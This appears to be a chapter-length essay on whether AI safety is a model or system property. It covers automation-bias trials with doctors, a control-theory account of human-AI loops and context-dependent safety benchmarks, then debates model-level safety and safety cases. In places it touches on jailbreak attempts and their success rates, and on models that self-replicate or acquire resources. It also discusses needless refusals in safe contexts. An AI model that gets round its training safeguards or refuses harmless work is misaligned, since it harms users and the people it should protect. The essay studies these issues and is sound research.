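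*Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* reports an experiment on misuse, conducted in Pakistan in the summer of 2025. The 44 doctors who took part had all completed 20 hours of training on AI, including how to evaluate its answers critically. Each had 75 minutes to diagnose six written cases and could consult recommendations from ChatGPT-4o. Half the doctors, chosen at random, received the original recommendations. The other half received a set in which the researchers had inserted errors into three of the six.

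Doctors given sound advice scored 84.9 per cent for diagnostic reasoning, and those given flawed advice scored 73.3 per cent. After adjustment, the gap was 14 points (95 per cent confidence interval 8.3 to 19.7). If both groups did equally well on the three cases where both had sound advice, the errors lowered scores by about 28 points on each case with flawed advice. Using the advice was optional, and about 70 per cent of each group used it, according to NEJM Clinician's summary of the trial.

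The trial did not include doctors working without AI, so it doesn't show whether the doctors would have done better by ignoring it. Another trial in Pakistan, *The impact of large language models on diagnostic reasoning among LLM-trained physicians*, made that comparison. Its 58 doctors had similar training. Those who could consult a language model scored 71.4 per cent, against 42.6 per cent for those with only conventional resources, and both groups took about the same time. The model alone scored 11.5 points higher than the doctors who used it, so those doctors may well have lost more by rejecting good advice than by accepting bad advice.

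Reliance can also help and harm the same group of people. Rosbach, Ammeling and colleagues (2026, *Stuck on Suggestions*) asked 28 trained pathology experts to estimate the percentage of tumour cells in 20 images, first alone and then, at least two weeks later, with an AI's estimate. The AI improved their performance overall, but they also gave up correct estimates for incorrect ones after seeing wrong advice, at a rate of about 7 per cent. Time pressure did not make this more common, but it made the resulting errors larger.

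Researchers often measure this influence with the "weight of advice":

weight of advice = (final estimate − first estimate) ÷ (advice − first estimate)

If a pathologist first estimates 40 per cent, sees an AI estimate of 60 and settles on 50, the weight given to the AI's estimate is 0.5. Using a related statistical model, Rosbach and colleagues found that the AI's estimate counted for nearly as much as the expert's own. They treat this as evidence of anchoring, the tendency to give too much weight to a number one has seen, but note that a weight of about a half is generally rational when advice is honest and independent. The weight measures only how far people moved towards the AI's estimate, so judging whether they should have moved that far requires a comparison with the correct answer.

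Experience offers some protection against wrong automated advice. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a 2026 review, describes an experiment in which 27 radiologists rated mammograms with suggestions from what they believed was a new AI product. When a suggestion was wrong, the share of correct ratings fell from about 80 per cent to 20 per cent among inexperienced readers, and from 82 to 46 per cent among very experienced ones. The drop is probably larger than it would be in a clinic, because the researchers made the first ten suggestions correct to build trust and nearly a third of the rest wrong. *Survey for Categorising Explainable AI Studies Using Data Analysis Task Frameworks* (2025) found much weaker automation bias, or none, in studies that gave experts tasks from their own work. Many of the stronger results came from paid online participants who had little reason to check the advice.

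Telling people to "trust the AI less" is therefore likely to help in some settings and do harm in others. An August 2026 essay in the medical journal *JAMA*, as reported by Medical Economics, argues that where AI alone is consistently better than people alone, it also outperforms people and AI working together. If so, a doctor's review could make care worse on average, which is a problem for laws that require human oversight. But review could still help a particular patient, because the doctor may know something that the AI was never told.

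### A formal account of the loop

In each of these cases, an output changes what a person believes and does, which changes the situation in which the next output takes effect. Bajcsy and Fisac (2024), in *Human-AI Safety*, use the mathematics of control engineering to describe this loop, mainly for AI systems such as chatbots. The Strasbourg autopilot fits their description well enough to illustrate the terms.

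| Symbol | Meaning | At Strasbourg, if the crew confused the modes |
|---|---|---|
| s | The state of the world | Height, speed and terrain |
| z_H | The person's internal state: beliefs and intentions | The pilots think they have set an angle |
| z_AI | The machine's internal state, including its picture of the world and the person | Vertical speed mode, with a target of 3,300 feet a minute down |
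| a_H | The person's action | Setting the value, or failing to correct it |
| a_AI | The machine's action, including what it displays | Starting the descent and displaying "-33" |
| F | The failure set: combinations of s and z_H that violate a critical human need | The aircraft hits the ground |

At each step, all three states change:

next s = f(s, a_AI, a_H)

next z_H = g(z_H, a_AI, a_H, what the person observes)

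next z_AI = h(z_AI, a_AI, a_H, what the machine observes)

The failure set includes z_H because some harms, such as psychological injury, occur in the person's internal state. The machine can't observe that state directly, so in practice it has to use F_AI, the set of its own internal states in which it judges that a failure may have occurred.

Safety then means more than being outside the failure set now. A car that accelerates towards stopped traffic has not yet hit anything, but it may soon be unable to avoid a crash. Bajcsy and Fisac therefore call a state safe only if the machine has some way of acting that will keep the loop out of failure from then on, whatever the person does within stated limits:

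z_AI is safe ⇔ there is a machine policy such that, for every human policy within the limits, the loop never enters F_AI

They treat this as a game between the machine and an imaginary opponent who chooses the worst allowed human response. If the machine can always win, the state is safe. A "safety filter" could use this result while the system runs, checking each output the AI proposes. It would let the output through if a cautious fallback policy could still prevent failure afterwards, and replace it if not.

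The main example is a child who asks a chatbot how to make popcorn. The chatbot tells the child to take a bowl, and later to put it in the microwave. A metal bowl may start a fire, so the filter should make the chatbot specify a microwave-safe one.

Whether "take a bowl" is itself unsafe depends on what one assumes the child might do next. If the child waits for each instruction, the chatbot can still mention metal in its next message, so by Bajcsy and Fisac's definition the state remains safe. If the child might put the bowl straight into the microwave, the chatbot has to give the warning at once.

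The account therefore needs three kinds of information about people. The first is what would count as a failure for a particular person, such as eating peanuts if they have an allergy. The second is a model of how outputs change what people believe. The third is the set of actions they might take next, which Bajcsy and Fisac call the predictive action bound. They regard this bound as part of the operational design domain, which therefore covers human behaviour as well as roads and weather.

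It is difficult to set the bound on people's actions. If it allows every possible action, hardly any useful output will pass, since a determined person can hurt themselves with almost any recipe. But the guarantee fails when someone acts outside the bound, so it can't be too narrow either. A designer who assumes that nurses answer every alarm could prove that a ward is safe, but the proof would stop applying once the nurses grew tired of false alarms and began ignoring some. The designer's model therefore has to include how each alarm changes a nurse's willingness to answer the next.

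Current research supplies only part of what a model of user responses would need. Bach, Kristiansen and colleagues (2023), in *Unpacking Human-AI Interaction in Safety-Critical Industries*, found that researchers mostly measure the interaction through users' own reports of, for example, their trust and attitudes. Those reports may help explain why a nurse ignores an alarm, but they don't cover everything the nurse might do. Bajcsy and Fisac suggest using language models to simulate varied human responses, and admit that learned models will probably support only statistical assurances for the foreseeable future. Their paper is a research plan, and when they wrote it, engineers had built safety filters of this kind only for physical systems such as robots. The plan is still useful, because designers who follow it must write down their assumptions about the user.

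### Human error or system hazard?

A sceptic might say that these are all human errors, and that calling them system hazards excuses the people who made them. The A320's modes were labelled, and the pilots were supposed to check each other. The doctors in Pakistan had spent 20 hours learning that AI makes mistakes. The French commission's criticism of the Strasbourg crew's cross-checking and monitoring gives this view some support.

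But it also concluded that the control seemed by its nature "to favour some mix-ups", and that crews could again fail to cross-check, whatever their training. It said in its report that it did not aim to establish fault. Blame is separate from prevention, since a pilot can be at fault for misreading a display that is also hazardous. By Leveson's definition, an aircraft descending towards a mountain is in a hazardous state regardless of who caused the descent.

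Researchers can test the objection by showing similar people different displays. In *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges*, Qazi, Ali and colleagues (2026) randomly divided 72 doctors with AI training into two groups. Both could consult ChatGPT-5.1 on six cases, three of them with deliberate errors. One group also saw the model's benchmark accuracy, plus an accuracy rating and a coloured traffic light for each recommendation. That group scored 7.6 points higher (95 per cent confidence interval 1.4 to 13.9).

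The errors fell when the display changed, which suggests that they didn't come only from careless doctors. But presentation alone may not explain the improvement, because the ratings came from three other language models and so gave the doctors new information. Designers also control how much work it takes to correct an output, which affects whether people do it. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) describes an experiment in which 2,784 people were less likely to correct an AI's wrong suggestions when doing so took extra work.

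Another test is to compare how often people make errors with and without the output. In *Real-Time Artificial Intelligence Diagnostic Copilot in Simulated Primary Care Consultations* (Cusacovich, Pinilla and Garcia Castro, 2026), 13 family doctors carried out 260 consultations with simulated patients, some with an AI assistant and some without any aids. The doctors' top three diagnoses included a correct one in 74.6 per cent of cases with the assistant and 62.3 per cent without it. The assistant's maker was involved in the study, and doctors normally have some reference material, so the benefit in practice may be smaller.

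In the same study, when the assistant was wrong, doctors who saw its suggestion gave the same wrong diagnosis 55.8 per cent of the time. Doctors who never saw the suggestion made the same mistake 38.8 per cent of the time, presumably because the cases were hard. Only the difference of 17 points could be due to the AI, and it was not statistically significant. Counting every match as automation bias would have blamed the assistant for many errors that the doctors would have made anyway.

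The objection therefore holds only for errors that would happen just as often without the output or with any practical alternative design. Two pilots who barely speak to each other are a danger in any airliner, but displaying the two missing zeros would probably have prevented the error at Strasbourg. Designers still have to choose remedies carefully, because adding an alarm for every known human error would give pilots the same problem as the nurses.

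## Experiments on AI advice given to different people

Pilots and doctors have some training in questioning a machine's output, but most people who ask a chatbot about their debts or headaches have none. The chatbot also usually has little information about them. Researchers have begun to test how much this matters by rating the same answer for different people, and by comparing how chatbots perform alone with how they perform when people use them.

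### Three layers of testing

In 2023, developers mostly tested AI systems in isolation, for instance by counting factual errors. Weidinger, Rauh and colleagues (2023), in *Sociotechnical Safety Evaluation of Generative AI Systems*, argued that such tests can give early warning of harm but can't establish whether a system is safe. The Google DeepMind researchers drew on Leveson's case against checking a system part by part and proposed two further layers of testing, each covering more context, with false information as their example.

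| Layer | What evaluators study | Example: false information |
|---|---|---|
| **Capability** | The system and its parts | How often does the system produce false statements? |
| **Human interaction** | People using the system | Do these users believe the statements, and does the product label AI content clearly? |
| **Systemic impact** | Effects on society | Does trust in shared media fall, and do institutions exist that can correct the errors? |

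Researchers can work on all three layers at once, and one test may serve two of them. For example, when a tester tries to trick a chatbot into giving harmful instructions, the result measures a capability, and the effort it took shows how much resistance a malicious user would meet.

### Identical answers, different readers

Kempermann, Raveenthiran and colleagues (2025), in *Safe for Whom?*, kept the advice the same and varied the person receiving it. They used language models to condense about 2,700 Reddit posts on health and personal finance into general questions without personal details, then kept 48 of these, six on each of eight themes such as debt and diet. OpenAI's GPT-5, Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4 and Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro, three leading models of the time, then answered the questions.

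Professionals who reported experience in healthcare or financial advice wrote profiles of invented clients with low, medium and high vulnerability. Each profile listed 14 facts, including income, debts, health and family situation. A highly vulnerable client had several problems that made one another worse, such as a low income, a chronic illness and nobody to help. The researchers kept three profiles per level for each theme, 72 in all.

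Another OpenAI model, o3, scored the safety of each answer from 1 (highly dangerous) to 7 (exceptionally safe), based on its estimates of how likely and how severe any harm would be and how well the answer guarded against it. It scored the answers for a generic user and again for the person in each profile.

| Average safety score | No profile | Low vulnerability | Medium | High |
|---|---|---|---|---|
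| Health, GPT-5 | 5.1 | 5.4 | 4.5 | 3.0 |
| Health, Claude Sonnet 4 | 5.0 | 5.1 | 4.0 | 2.8 |
| Health, Gemini 2.5 Pro | 5.1 | 5.3 | 4.2 | 2.9 |
| Finance, GPT-5 | 5.0 | 5.8 | 4.9 | 3.2 |
| Finance, Claude Sonnet 4 | 4.6 | 5.4 | 4.4 | 2.9 |
| Finance, Gemini 2.5 Pro | 4.9 | 5.6 | 4.7 | 3.0 |

For highly vulnerable people, the score fell from about 5 ("safe") to about 3 ("somewhat unsafe"). For people with few problems, the generic score was slightly too low. An evaluator who saw only the generic score would have concluded that all three models gave safe advice. A conference version of the paper, *Challenges of Evaluating LLM Safety for User Welfare* (2026), reports the same results.

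### A diet plan for a girl recovering from anorexia

One of the invented clients is Aisha Thompson, a 17-year-old in Detroit with one close friend. She has recently regained a healthy weight after anorexia and is still in therapy. The question is how to lose weight without a gym or an expensive diet plan.

The answer is a sensible, cheap programme for most adults who want to lose weight. It recommends eating a little less, moving more, weighing oneself once or twice a week and measuring one's waist every two weeks. If weight has not changed after two or three weeks, it recommends cutting another 150 to 200 calories a day. The judge gave this answer 5 out of 7 without the profile and 2 or 3 with it.

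Weighing, measuring and restricting food can trigger a relapse in somebody recovering from anorexia. Aisha also has no spare weight to lose, so the more closely she follows the plan, the more it is likely to harm her. The answer includes advice for people with a history of disordered eating to consult a health professional, but only in its last line, after the full instructions. Putting that advice first would barely inconvenience other readers.

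The researchers' other worked case is less convincing. James, a delivery driver with two children, earns $18,000 a year, owes $3,500 on credit cards and asks what to do with a small inheritance. Kempermann and colleagues object to the advice to put the money in a savings account while he decides, because his debt costs far more than the savings would earn. But the next step in the answer is to pay off any debt with interest above 7 or 8 per cent. If his cards charge 20 per cent and the account pays 4, leaving $3,500 in savings costs him about $47 a month, so a short delay would do little damage. The complaint that terms such as "CD ladder" might put him off acting at all is more plausible.

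### How much of the drop to believe

The instructions to the judge may have caused part of the drop. When the judge had the user's profile, its instructions let it score a highly vulnerable user one point lower than its other rules suggested, and a user with strong resources one point higher. The version without a profile had no such rule. If the judge always made this adjustment, it would explain about half of the two-point drop. Kempermann and colleagues describe the wording changes between the two versions as minimal, which is hard to reconcile with this rule.

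They also did not compare the judge's scores with those of human experts, which they call a fundamental limitation. They are somewhat reassured that they found the same pattern for three models and two subjects. But the same judge produced all six sets of scores, so any bias it had would appear in all of them.

Other research gives reason for caution about such judges. In *Safety is Contextual, LLM-Judges Are Not*, Alloula, Licini and colleagues (2026) tested 13 language models that classify requests as safe or unsafe. Explaining new slang to the models improved a measure of their accuracy by about 10 per cent on average. But when the researchers changed the definition of "unsafe", the models mostly kept using the one they had learned in training. The judge in Kempermann's study clearly reacted to the profiles, but its assessment of what endangers a poor or sick person may depend more on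 its training than on the written scale.

The scores are therefore a machine's predictions about invented people. Nobody followed the advice, so the study didn't measure actual harm, and three profiles per level can't represent everyone who is ill or in debt. The direction of the result is still believable, because cases like Aisha's make sense on medical grounds whatever score a judge gives them, but the size of the drop is much less certain.

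### Telling the chatbot more

People might protect themselves by mentioning their circumstances. Kempermann and colleagues tested this by adding one, three or five facts from the profile to each question and collecting new answers. To choose the facts, they asked ten professionals per theme which ones mattered most for safe advice, and 100 regular users of language models per theme which ones they would most likely mention.

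The choice made no significant difference overall, because the two groups' top fives were nearly the same, sharing an average of 4.5 facts for health and 3.75 for finance. It could still matter to one person. For questions about diet, the professionals ranked health first and the users ranked age first. A chatbot given only the top-ranked fact about Aisha would be told about her anorexia under the professionals' order, but only that she is 17 under the users' order.

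The professionals sometimes disagreed about what matters. On a scale where 1 means complete agreement, their agreement was 0.84 for debt but only 0.15 for drinking, gambling and similar habits. Analysts who choose the variables for a context table face the same difficulty.

The score for highly vulnerable people rose from about 3 to almost 4 when the question included five facts. The gap between the ratings with and without the profile shrank from about 1.8 points to 0.8 for finance, and from just over 2 to about 1.4 for health. Disclosure therefore removed more than half the gap for finance, though Kempermann and colleagues call its effect minimal.

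They conclude that disclosure cannot replace an evaluator who knows the whole profile. That is good advice, but the remaining gap is weak evidence for it. A judge that may take a point off for high vulnerability could produce a gap of up to a point even if the chatbot's answer were perfect. The experiment also used single questions and left out the follow-up questions a chatbot might ask and the memory features that carry facts over from earlier conversations.

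### Chatbots alone and chatbots in use

Being able to add forgotten details in a real conversation did not help people much in the largest of these experiments. In *Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public*, Bean, Payne and colleagues (2026) asked 1,298 adults in the UK to work through medical scenarios as if they were the patient at home. Three doctors wrote the ten scenarios and agreed on the right course of action for each, from self-care to calling an ambulance. Four other doctors listed the conditions a patient should consider.

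The researchers randomly assigned each participant to one of three language models (GPT-4o, Llama 3 or Command R+) or to a control group, whose members could use whatever they would normally use. Most of the control group used a search engine or went straight to a trusted website, usually the National Health Service's. Each group produced 600 responses. The researchers also gave the full scenarios directly to the models.

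| | GPT-4o | Llama 3 | Command R+ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model alone names a relevant condition | 94.7% | 99.2% | 90.8% |
| Model mentions one while talking to a participant | 65.7% | 67.0% | 73.2% |
| Participant then names one | Under 34.5% | Under 34.5% | Under 34.5% |
| Model alone chooses the right course of action | 64.7% | 48.8% | 55.5% |
| Participant with the model chooses it | Under 44.2% | Under 44.2% | Under 44.2% |

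The odds of naming a relevant condition were 1.76 times as high in the control group as among people with a chatbot. The groups did not differ significantly in how often they chose the right course of action, and most people in every group chose wrongly.

Information went missing in both directions between participants and models. Bean and colleagues read 30 of the conversations closely and found that in 16, the participant's first message left out necessary details. Only seven of those participants supplied more later. Two people with the same scenario, a bleed around the brain, both described a terrible headache, a stiff neck and sensitivity to light. GPT-4o correctly told one of them, who had also mentioned that the headache came on suddenly, to seek emergency care. It told the other, who had not mentioned this, to lie down in a dark room.

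Many participants received good advice from the models but didn't use it, often because they failed to recognise it, which is the opposite of automation bias. The models mentioned an average of 2.2 conditions per conversation, of which 34 per cent were right. Of the conditions in participants' final answers, 39 per cent were right, only slightly more than in the models' unsorted suggestions. The doctors in Pakistan who consulted a language model did far better than those without one. The tasks and models were different, but the contrast suggests that people need some medical knowledge to benefit.

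Two kinds of test without human participants did not predict these results. The models did well on matching questions from medical licensing exams, but in several cases a model scored above 80 per cent while people using it scored below 20 per cent. The researchers also replaced the participants with a language model that played the patient. These simulated patients named a relevant condition 61 per cent of the time, and how hard they found a scenario was unrelated to how hard people found it. This is a reason for caution about studies such as *MentalHospital* (2026), which compares 12 models with psychiatric clinicians and trainees in a virtual environment. Such a study can rank models against clinicians, but it may not show what real patients would leave out.

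Bean and colleagues did not measure harm either. Their participants were healthy enough to complete an online study, for which they were paid £2.25, and somebody in real pain might describe it more fully or panic. The models date from 2024, and current ones have much more medical knowledge. But when the 2024 models were given the full scenario, they already named a relevant condition about 95 per cent of the time, so more medical knowledge could have added very little on that measure. A model that asked better questions and explained its answers more clearly might have helped a great deal.

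### One request in two settings

*CASE-Bench* (Sun, Zhan and colleagues, 2025) studied how people judge whether a chatbot should answer a request when they know the circumstances. According to Stanford AIMS Lab's *CASE-Bench* page, the test uses 450 requests that look harmful, each with one safe and one unsafe context, and about 21 people judged each of the 900 combinations. Sun and colleagues built the contexts from elements of Nissenbaum's theory of contextual integrity, such as who is asking and on what terms.

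The context changed people's judgements, and the probability that chance alone would produce such a difference was below 0.0001. With nearly 19,000 judgements, even a modest effect could produce a probability that low, so the figure shows that the effect is real but doesn't measure its size. Sun and colleagues write in their plain-language summary that people judged the same response "very differently depending on the situation".

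The Stanford lab reported that language models agreed with the human majority in 78 to 89 per cent of cases. Commercial models differed from people most often in the safe contexts, where refusing helps nobody. But participants could take the stated context as true, whereas a chatbot usually cannot check it and may be talking to a burglar who claims to be a locksmith. The experiment therefore shows the value of knowing the context, and an unverified claim about the context is worth less.

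### How far testing has moved

Many newer tests build context into the question. *Is Safety Standard Same for Everyone?* (2025) tested 18 models on requests that are risky for a particular user, such as someone with depression, and the models' average safety score was only 18.6 per cent. *OpenSafeIntent* (Uppaal, Lyu and colleagues, 2026) keeps the task the same but uses a benign, an ambiguous and a malicious version of each request. *MTMCS-Bench* (Liu, Kim and colleagues) extends the approach to conversations about images, in which a harmful aim may emerge gradually. Researchers have also begun to test agents. *CI-Work* (Fu, Qin and colleagues) simulated office tasks to see whether an agent passes on what a colleague needs without leaking confidential material, and found leaks were common.

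These tests clearly improve on counting factual errors, but most of them still examine a model's reply to a written description of a person, so they remain close to the capability layer in Weidinger's scheme. Bean and colleagues studied the human interaction layer by recruiting over a thousand people. This costs more and takes longer than running a benchmark, and by the time they published, newer models had replaced the ones they tested.

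None of these experiments tests the systemic layer. "See a doctor" is nearly always safe advice for one person, but if chatbots gave it to millions of people with colds, doctors might have no appointments left for the seriously ill. Bean and colleagues looked for an early sign of this and found no significant evidence that chatbot users judged their scenarios more urgent than the control group did. They recommend watching for this effect as chatbot use grows.

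### Context against output

These experiments support the claim that context contributes to harm. People judged a request differently when the circumstances changed, and a language model gave different scores when it had information about who was asking. Judgements are only a stand-in for harm, but they are unlikely to be wrong about the danger of a diet plan for a girl with anorexia.

The claim that no output can be classed as safe without its context is harder to test. The diet plan is a good example of an answer that looks safe until one knows the reader, but Kempermann and colleagues had instructed the model that drafted their questions to choose ones whose safest answer depends heavily on personal circumstances. A test would have to start with the blandest answers available and look for a realistic person whom each could hurt. CASE-Bench does treat one category, requests about child-related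 crimes, as unsafe in every context, according to BriansIDP's *CASE-Bench* code repository. The researchers took this rule from an earlier benchmark, so it is a policy decision rather than an experimental finding. It is also consistent with the claim, which allows for outputs that are always dangerous.

Kempermann's scores allow a rough test of the claim that context often matters more than the output. Replacing a low-vulnerability profile with a high-vulnerability one lowered the average score by 2.3 to 2.6 points, while replacing one model with another changed it by about half a point at most. But the judge's allowance could account for two points of the drop between profiles, which would leave a difference about as large as the one between models. The three models were also all good and gave similar advice. An answer that told Aisha to fast for a week would presumably have widened the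 range of outputs a great deal.

Bean's results support the claim better. When the models worked alone, the best and worst were 16 points apart in choosing the right course of action. When people used them, no group differed significantly from people without a chatbot. The choice among the three models apparently made little difference to these users.

Zheng, Hu and colleagues (2025) report an experiment on refusals in *Let Them Down Easy!*. They asked 480 people to imagine a harmless or a malicious reason for a request, then to rate one of five kinds of reply, from a flat refusal to full help. Here, by contrast, the reason had almost no effect on the ratings, while the kind of reply had a large effect. A vague, partial answer cut negative reactions by more than half compared with a flat refusal. But the ratings measured how users felt, and people who imagined a malicious purpose were also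 happy to get full help. They did not include the views of anyone who would be harmed by that help. How well the reply matched the user's expectations explained the ratings best, and that match depends on the person as well as the reply.

Researchers could make a fairer comparison by giving good, mediocre and bad answers to people in different circumstances and following what happened to them. If those people had real illnesses or debts, this would mean deliberately giving some of them bad advice. Researchers could still compare answers that are all acceptable, or study records of advice people have already received, though nobody would have assigned those recorded answers at random.

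## The dispute over whether an AI model can be safe by itself

A company that releases a chatbot to the public cannot check whether each answer is safe for the person who will read it, so it has to judge the model as a whole. It usually does this by testing what the model can do, training it to refuse some requests and publishing the results. Researchers disagree about whether this procedure can ever show that a model is safe, or whether a model can only be safe for a particular use.

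### The marketer and the fraudster

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, two Princeton computer scientists, made the case against model-level safety in *AI safety is not a model property* (2024), an essay for their newsletter AI Snake Oil. Their argument is mainly about misuse and has three steps:

1. Whether an output does harm depends largely on the context in which somebody uses it.
2. The model often lacks information about that context, and a person who intends harm can withhold it.
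3. Developers therefore cannot secure safety in the model alone, and most defences against misuse have to be elsewhere.

Their best example is phishing. A phishing email may mention an urgent deadline and ask the reader to open an attachment, as thousands of honest emails do every day. The danger is in the attachment, which the model that wrote the email never sees. If a marketer and a fraudster send the model exactly the same request, x, then

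P(refuse | x, marketer) = P(refuse | x, fraudster)

A model that refuses 90 per cent of fraudsters will also refuse 90 per cent of marketers. Fraudsters don't need to trick the model, so making it harder to trick doesn't help.

Narayanan and Kapoor make similar points about bioweapons and disinformation. They write that information about making pathogens is already on the internet and that the hard parts come later, such as obtaining materials, growing cells without infecting oneself and spreading the pathogen. Most questions a terrorist would ask along the way are ordinary biology questions. A propagandist can ask for accurate summaries of news stories and add the misleading part afterwards.

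The first two steps are well supported. The experiments with user profiles also suggest that the same answer can suit one reader and endanger another. But the conclusion needs a further premise about costs, because a model that can't tell two people apart can still refuse both. Whether it should depends on what each refusal prevents and what it costs:

refuse if p × H > (1 − p) × B

Here p is the share of people making the request who would use the answer to do harm, H is the extra harm each of them could do with it, and B is the benefit to each of the others. For work emails, p is tiny and B is considerable, so refusing everyone would be absurd. For other requests, the total harm from answering would outweigh the total benefit.

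Narayanan and Kapoor first listed sexual images made without the subject's consent as an exception to their rule. They withdrew the exception after a reader pointed out that the model can't know whether the subject has consented, but added that refusing to make any nude images is still a worthwhile trade-off. The developer needs no extra context to make that trade-off, only a rough idea of who is asking and what they would lose if refused. The remaining exceptions are sexual images of children, which are wrong however they are used, and copyrighted text that a model has memorised.

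### Where a measure works best

Cullen O'Keefe, a lawyer who works on AI policy, replied in May 2024 with an essay called *AI Safety is Sometimes a Model Property*. O'Keefe makes a practical claim, that changing the model is sometimes the best way to make AI safer. Other measures belong in the product built around the model or in the place where people use it. Choosing among these levels takes skill, and a blanket rule for or against any of them doesn't help.

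Some evidence now supports O'Keefe's view. OpenAI tested its GPT-6 Astra model with requests for forbidden hacking help, written to get past its training. Astra refused 91.5 per cent of them, compared with 59 per cent for the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol. OpenAI credits new training techniques for the improvement.

That is a large improvement, but a patient attacker could still succeed. If each attempt had an independent 8.5 per cent chance of success, at least one of ten attempts would succeed about 59 per cent of the time. Real attempts are not independent, but the calculation shows why a developer would also want to detect an account that keeps trying. OpenAI says it has trained Astra to refuse a broader range of requests from users it has flagged as high risk. A system outside the model then supplies some of the missing context, and the model acts on it.

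None of this refutes Narayanan and Kapoor, who had written that developers might be able to fix such tricks and that their argument concerned misuse that involves no trick. They also said that training models to refuse was not useless. The two sides mostly disagree about emphasis, and O'Keefe's "sometimes" is the better summary because it draws attention to the drawbacks in each case.

### Is "safe general-purpose AI" a contradiction?

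Roel Dobbe of Delft University of Technology, who helped write the PHASE guideline for applying STPA to AI, takes a much stronger position. His *System Safety and Artificial Intelligence* (2022) applies seven of Leveson's lessons to AI, including her distinction between reliability and safety. Weather forecasts for aviation are often wrong, but pilots can update them with live measurements and know how to respond to surprises. Facial recognition does more harm as it becomes more accurate if the people using it want to persecute a minority.

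Dobbe also draws on Leveson's view that accidents involve the whole system, and applies it to software that predicts where crimes will occur. Programmers can correct a statistical bias in the model, but if officers still patrol some neighbourhoods too heavily, they will make more arrests there. If the police then retrain the model on those arrest records, the bias returns. Dobbe also recommends STAMP's constraints, because training a model towards a goal only makes bad outputs less likely.

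The first International AI Safety Report, which 96 experts wrote for a 2025 intergovernmental summit in Paris, defined the safety of an AI system as "the property of avoiding harmful outputs". Dobbe (2025), in *AI Safety is Stuck in Technical Terms*, replied that this describes reliability rather than safety, and that "safe general-purpose AI" is an oxymoron. Dobbe gives two reasons, one better than the other.

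One argument concerns meaning. Dobbe extends Leveson's point about the valve to general-purpose models: they have no specified setting, so calling one safe is meaningless. By the same reasoning, calling one unsafe is also meaningless. Dobbe's answer of "In some ways, yes" to the question of whether general-purpose AI systems are fundamentally unsafe must therefore rest on something else.

One argument in this dispute rests on what Leveson calls the curse of flexibility. Steel and concrete limit what a bridge builder can attempt, but software has no such limits, so designers keep adding functions and patching the problems that result. They are then limited only by what people can understand, and the worst trouble starts when nobody knows what the software should or should not do. Dobbe considers generative AI the extreme case. Its developers cannot fully explain how it works, and other companies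 build products on it. This separates the people who know the software from those who know the hospital or factory where it will run.

This is a good reason to expect trouble, but it comes in degrees. It shows that a very flexible model is hard to prove safe, which is less than a contradiction in terms. A claim about a model by itself can also have a clear meaning if it covers every setting. If L is again the expected loss and T the most that people will accept, the claim for a model m is:

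L(m, c) ≤ T for every realistic context c

A model too weak to help anyone attack a power station meets this condition for that harm. A supplier who sells a car part for a stated range of vehicles makes a similar claim. The condition becomes harder to meet as models improve, so it is least useful for the models that worry people most.

Dobbe's practical advice still holds despite these objections. Dobbe suggests that when a mistake could kill somebody, engineers should often use a simpler system that they can analyse. This is sensible for predicting sepsis from a fixed set of measurements, but less helpful for a care-home robot that has to understand whatever a resident says, because a simple system probably couldn't do that.

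### Upstream and downstream

McDermid and colleagues describe the dispute in less combative terms. They call work on a model's general capabilities "upstream" safety and work on a product in its setting "downstream" safety.

| | Upstream | Downstream |
|---|---|---|
| **What people assess** | What a model can do, such as helping with a cyberattack | A product in a stated setting, such as a voyage planner on a ship |
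| **How they look for danger** | Benchmarks, field tests and red teaming, in which experts try to make the model misbehave | Tracing each hazard back to its possible causes |
| **Main controls** | More training, filters and protection against theft of the model | Backups, varied designs and very careful development of critical parts |
| **Timing** | Repeated as the model changes | Concentrated on the decision to put the product into use |

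McDermid and colleagues point out that the dangers on upstream lists are not hazards in the engineering sense. Google DeepMind's list, for example, includes a model's ability to acquire resources and run more copies of itself. Those copies might search for signs of cancer or only make pictures of cats. They compare such capabilities to an aircraft engine that bursts and cuts through power, hydraulic and fuel lines at once. Such a failure can spread in many directions, so it deserves study even before anyone knows which one it will take.

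Upstream researchers could adopt the engineers' distrust of safeguards that can fail together. Suppose two filters each miss 10 per cent of dangerous requests. If their misses are unrelated, only 1 per cent of those requests get past both. If a company built both filters from the same model, they may miss the same requests, in which case nearly 10 per cent still get through. Ariane 5's backup unit failed in this way because it was identical to the main one. McDermid and colleagues are therefore doubtful about plans to use one AI to confirm that another is safe, unless the two differ in design and training data.

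Downstream engineers need information that upstream testers already collect. For instance, AI models are known to do worse when conditions differ from their training data. An engineer working on a particular car can use that to ask whether French and German road signs differ and, where they look alike, whether they are the same size, so that the car can read them from the same distance. McDermid and colleagues admit that nobody has worked out how to do this systematically for general-purpose models, and that doing it by hand would take far too long.

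In many upstream tests, tricks also work in tens of per cent of attempts, whereas engineers may aim for less than one dangerous failure in a million hours. McDermid and colleagues say that how much this gap matters depends on the use. A successful trick could kill someone if the model sets the rate of a syringe pump, but does little harm if it only makes a chatbot write a rude poem.

Part of the dispute is over what "safety" means. Fearnley and Habli (2025), in *Concept Creep in Safe Artificial Intelligence*, trace how the term has widened. In engineering, it means freedom from unacceptable risk to health, property or the environment, and it depends on the setting. In AI, people also apply it to social injustice, human extinction and milder harms to mental wellbeing. An engineer who calls a model's safety meaningless and an AI researcher who calls the model safe may both be right by their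 own definitions. The difference matters when companies borrow engineers' methods as well as the term.

### Borrowed safety cases

One such method is the safety case, a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe for a given use in a given environment. Britain introduced it formally for nuclear power in 1965. Since 2024 researchers have sketched safety cases for advanced AI models, and both Anthropic and Google DeepMind refer to the method in their safety policies. As McDermid and colleagues summarise one influential scheme, a developer can argue in four ways:

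- The model is unable to cause a catastrophe in any realistic setting.
- Controls around it would prevent one.
- It is capable of causing one but reliably behaves as intended.
- A trustworthy AI adviser judges it safe.

Feakins, Habli and Morgan (2026), in *Clear, Compelling Arguments*, object that these AI versions leave out much of what made the method work and concentrate on whether a finished model passes its tests at release. Aircraft are safe to fly because engineers made careful decisions throughout design and construction, and the final tests only add to the evidence of safety. An AI developer's case should likewise cover what it chose to train the model on, what it changed when concerns arose, and what it will do until it withdraws the model.

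Feakins and colleagues also found faults in the arguments themselves. One sketch bases its claim that a system poses no risk of a new kind of cyberattack directly on test results, without explaining why those results support such a sweeping claim. Feakins and colleagues also suggest that a company's safety culture matters more when its model is powerful and hard to understand, whereas other researchers imply that it matters only as an argument about weak models.

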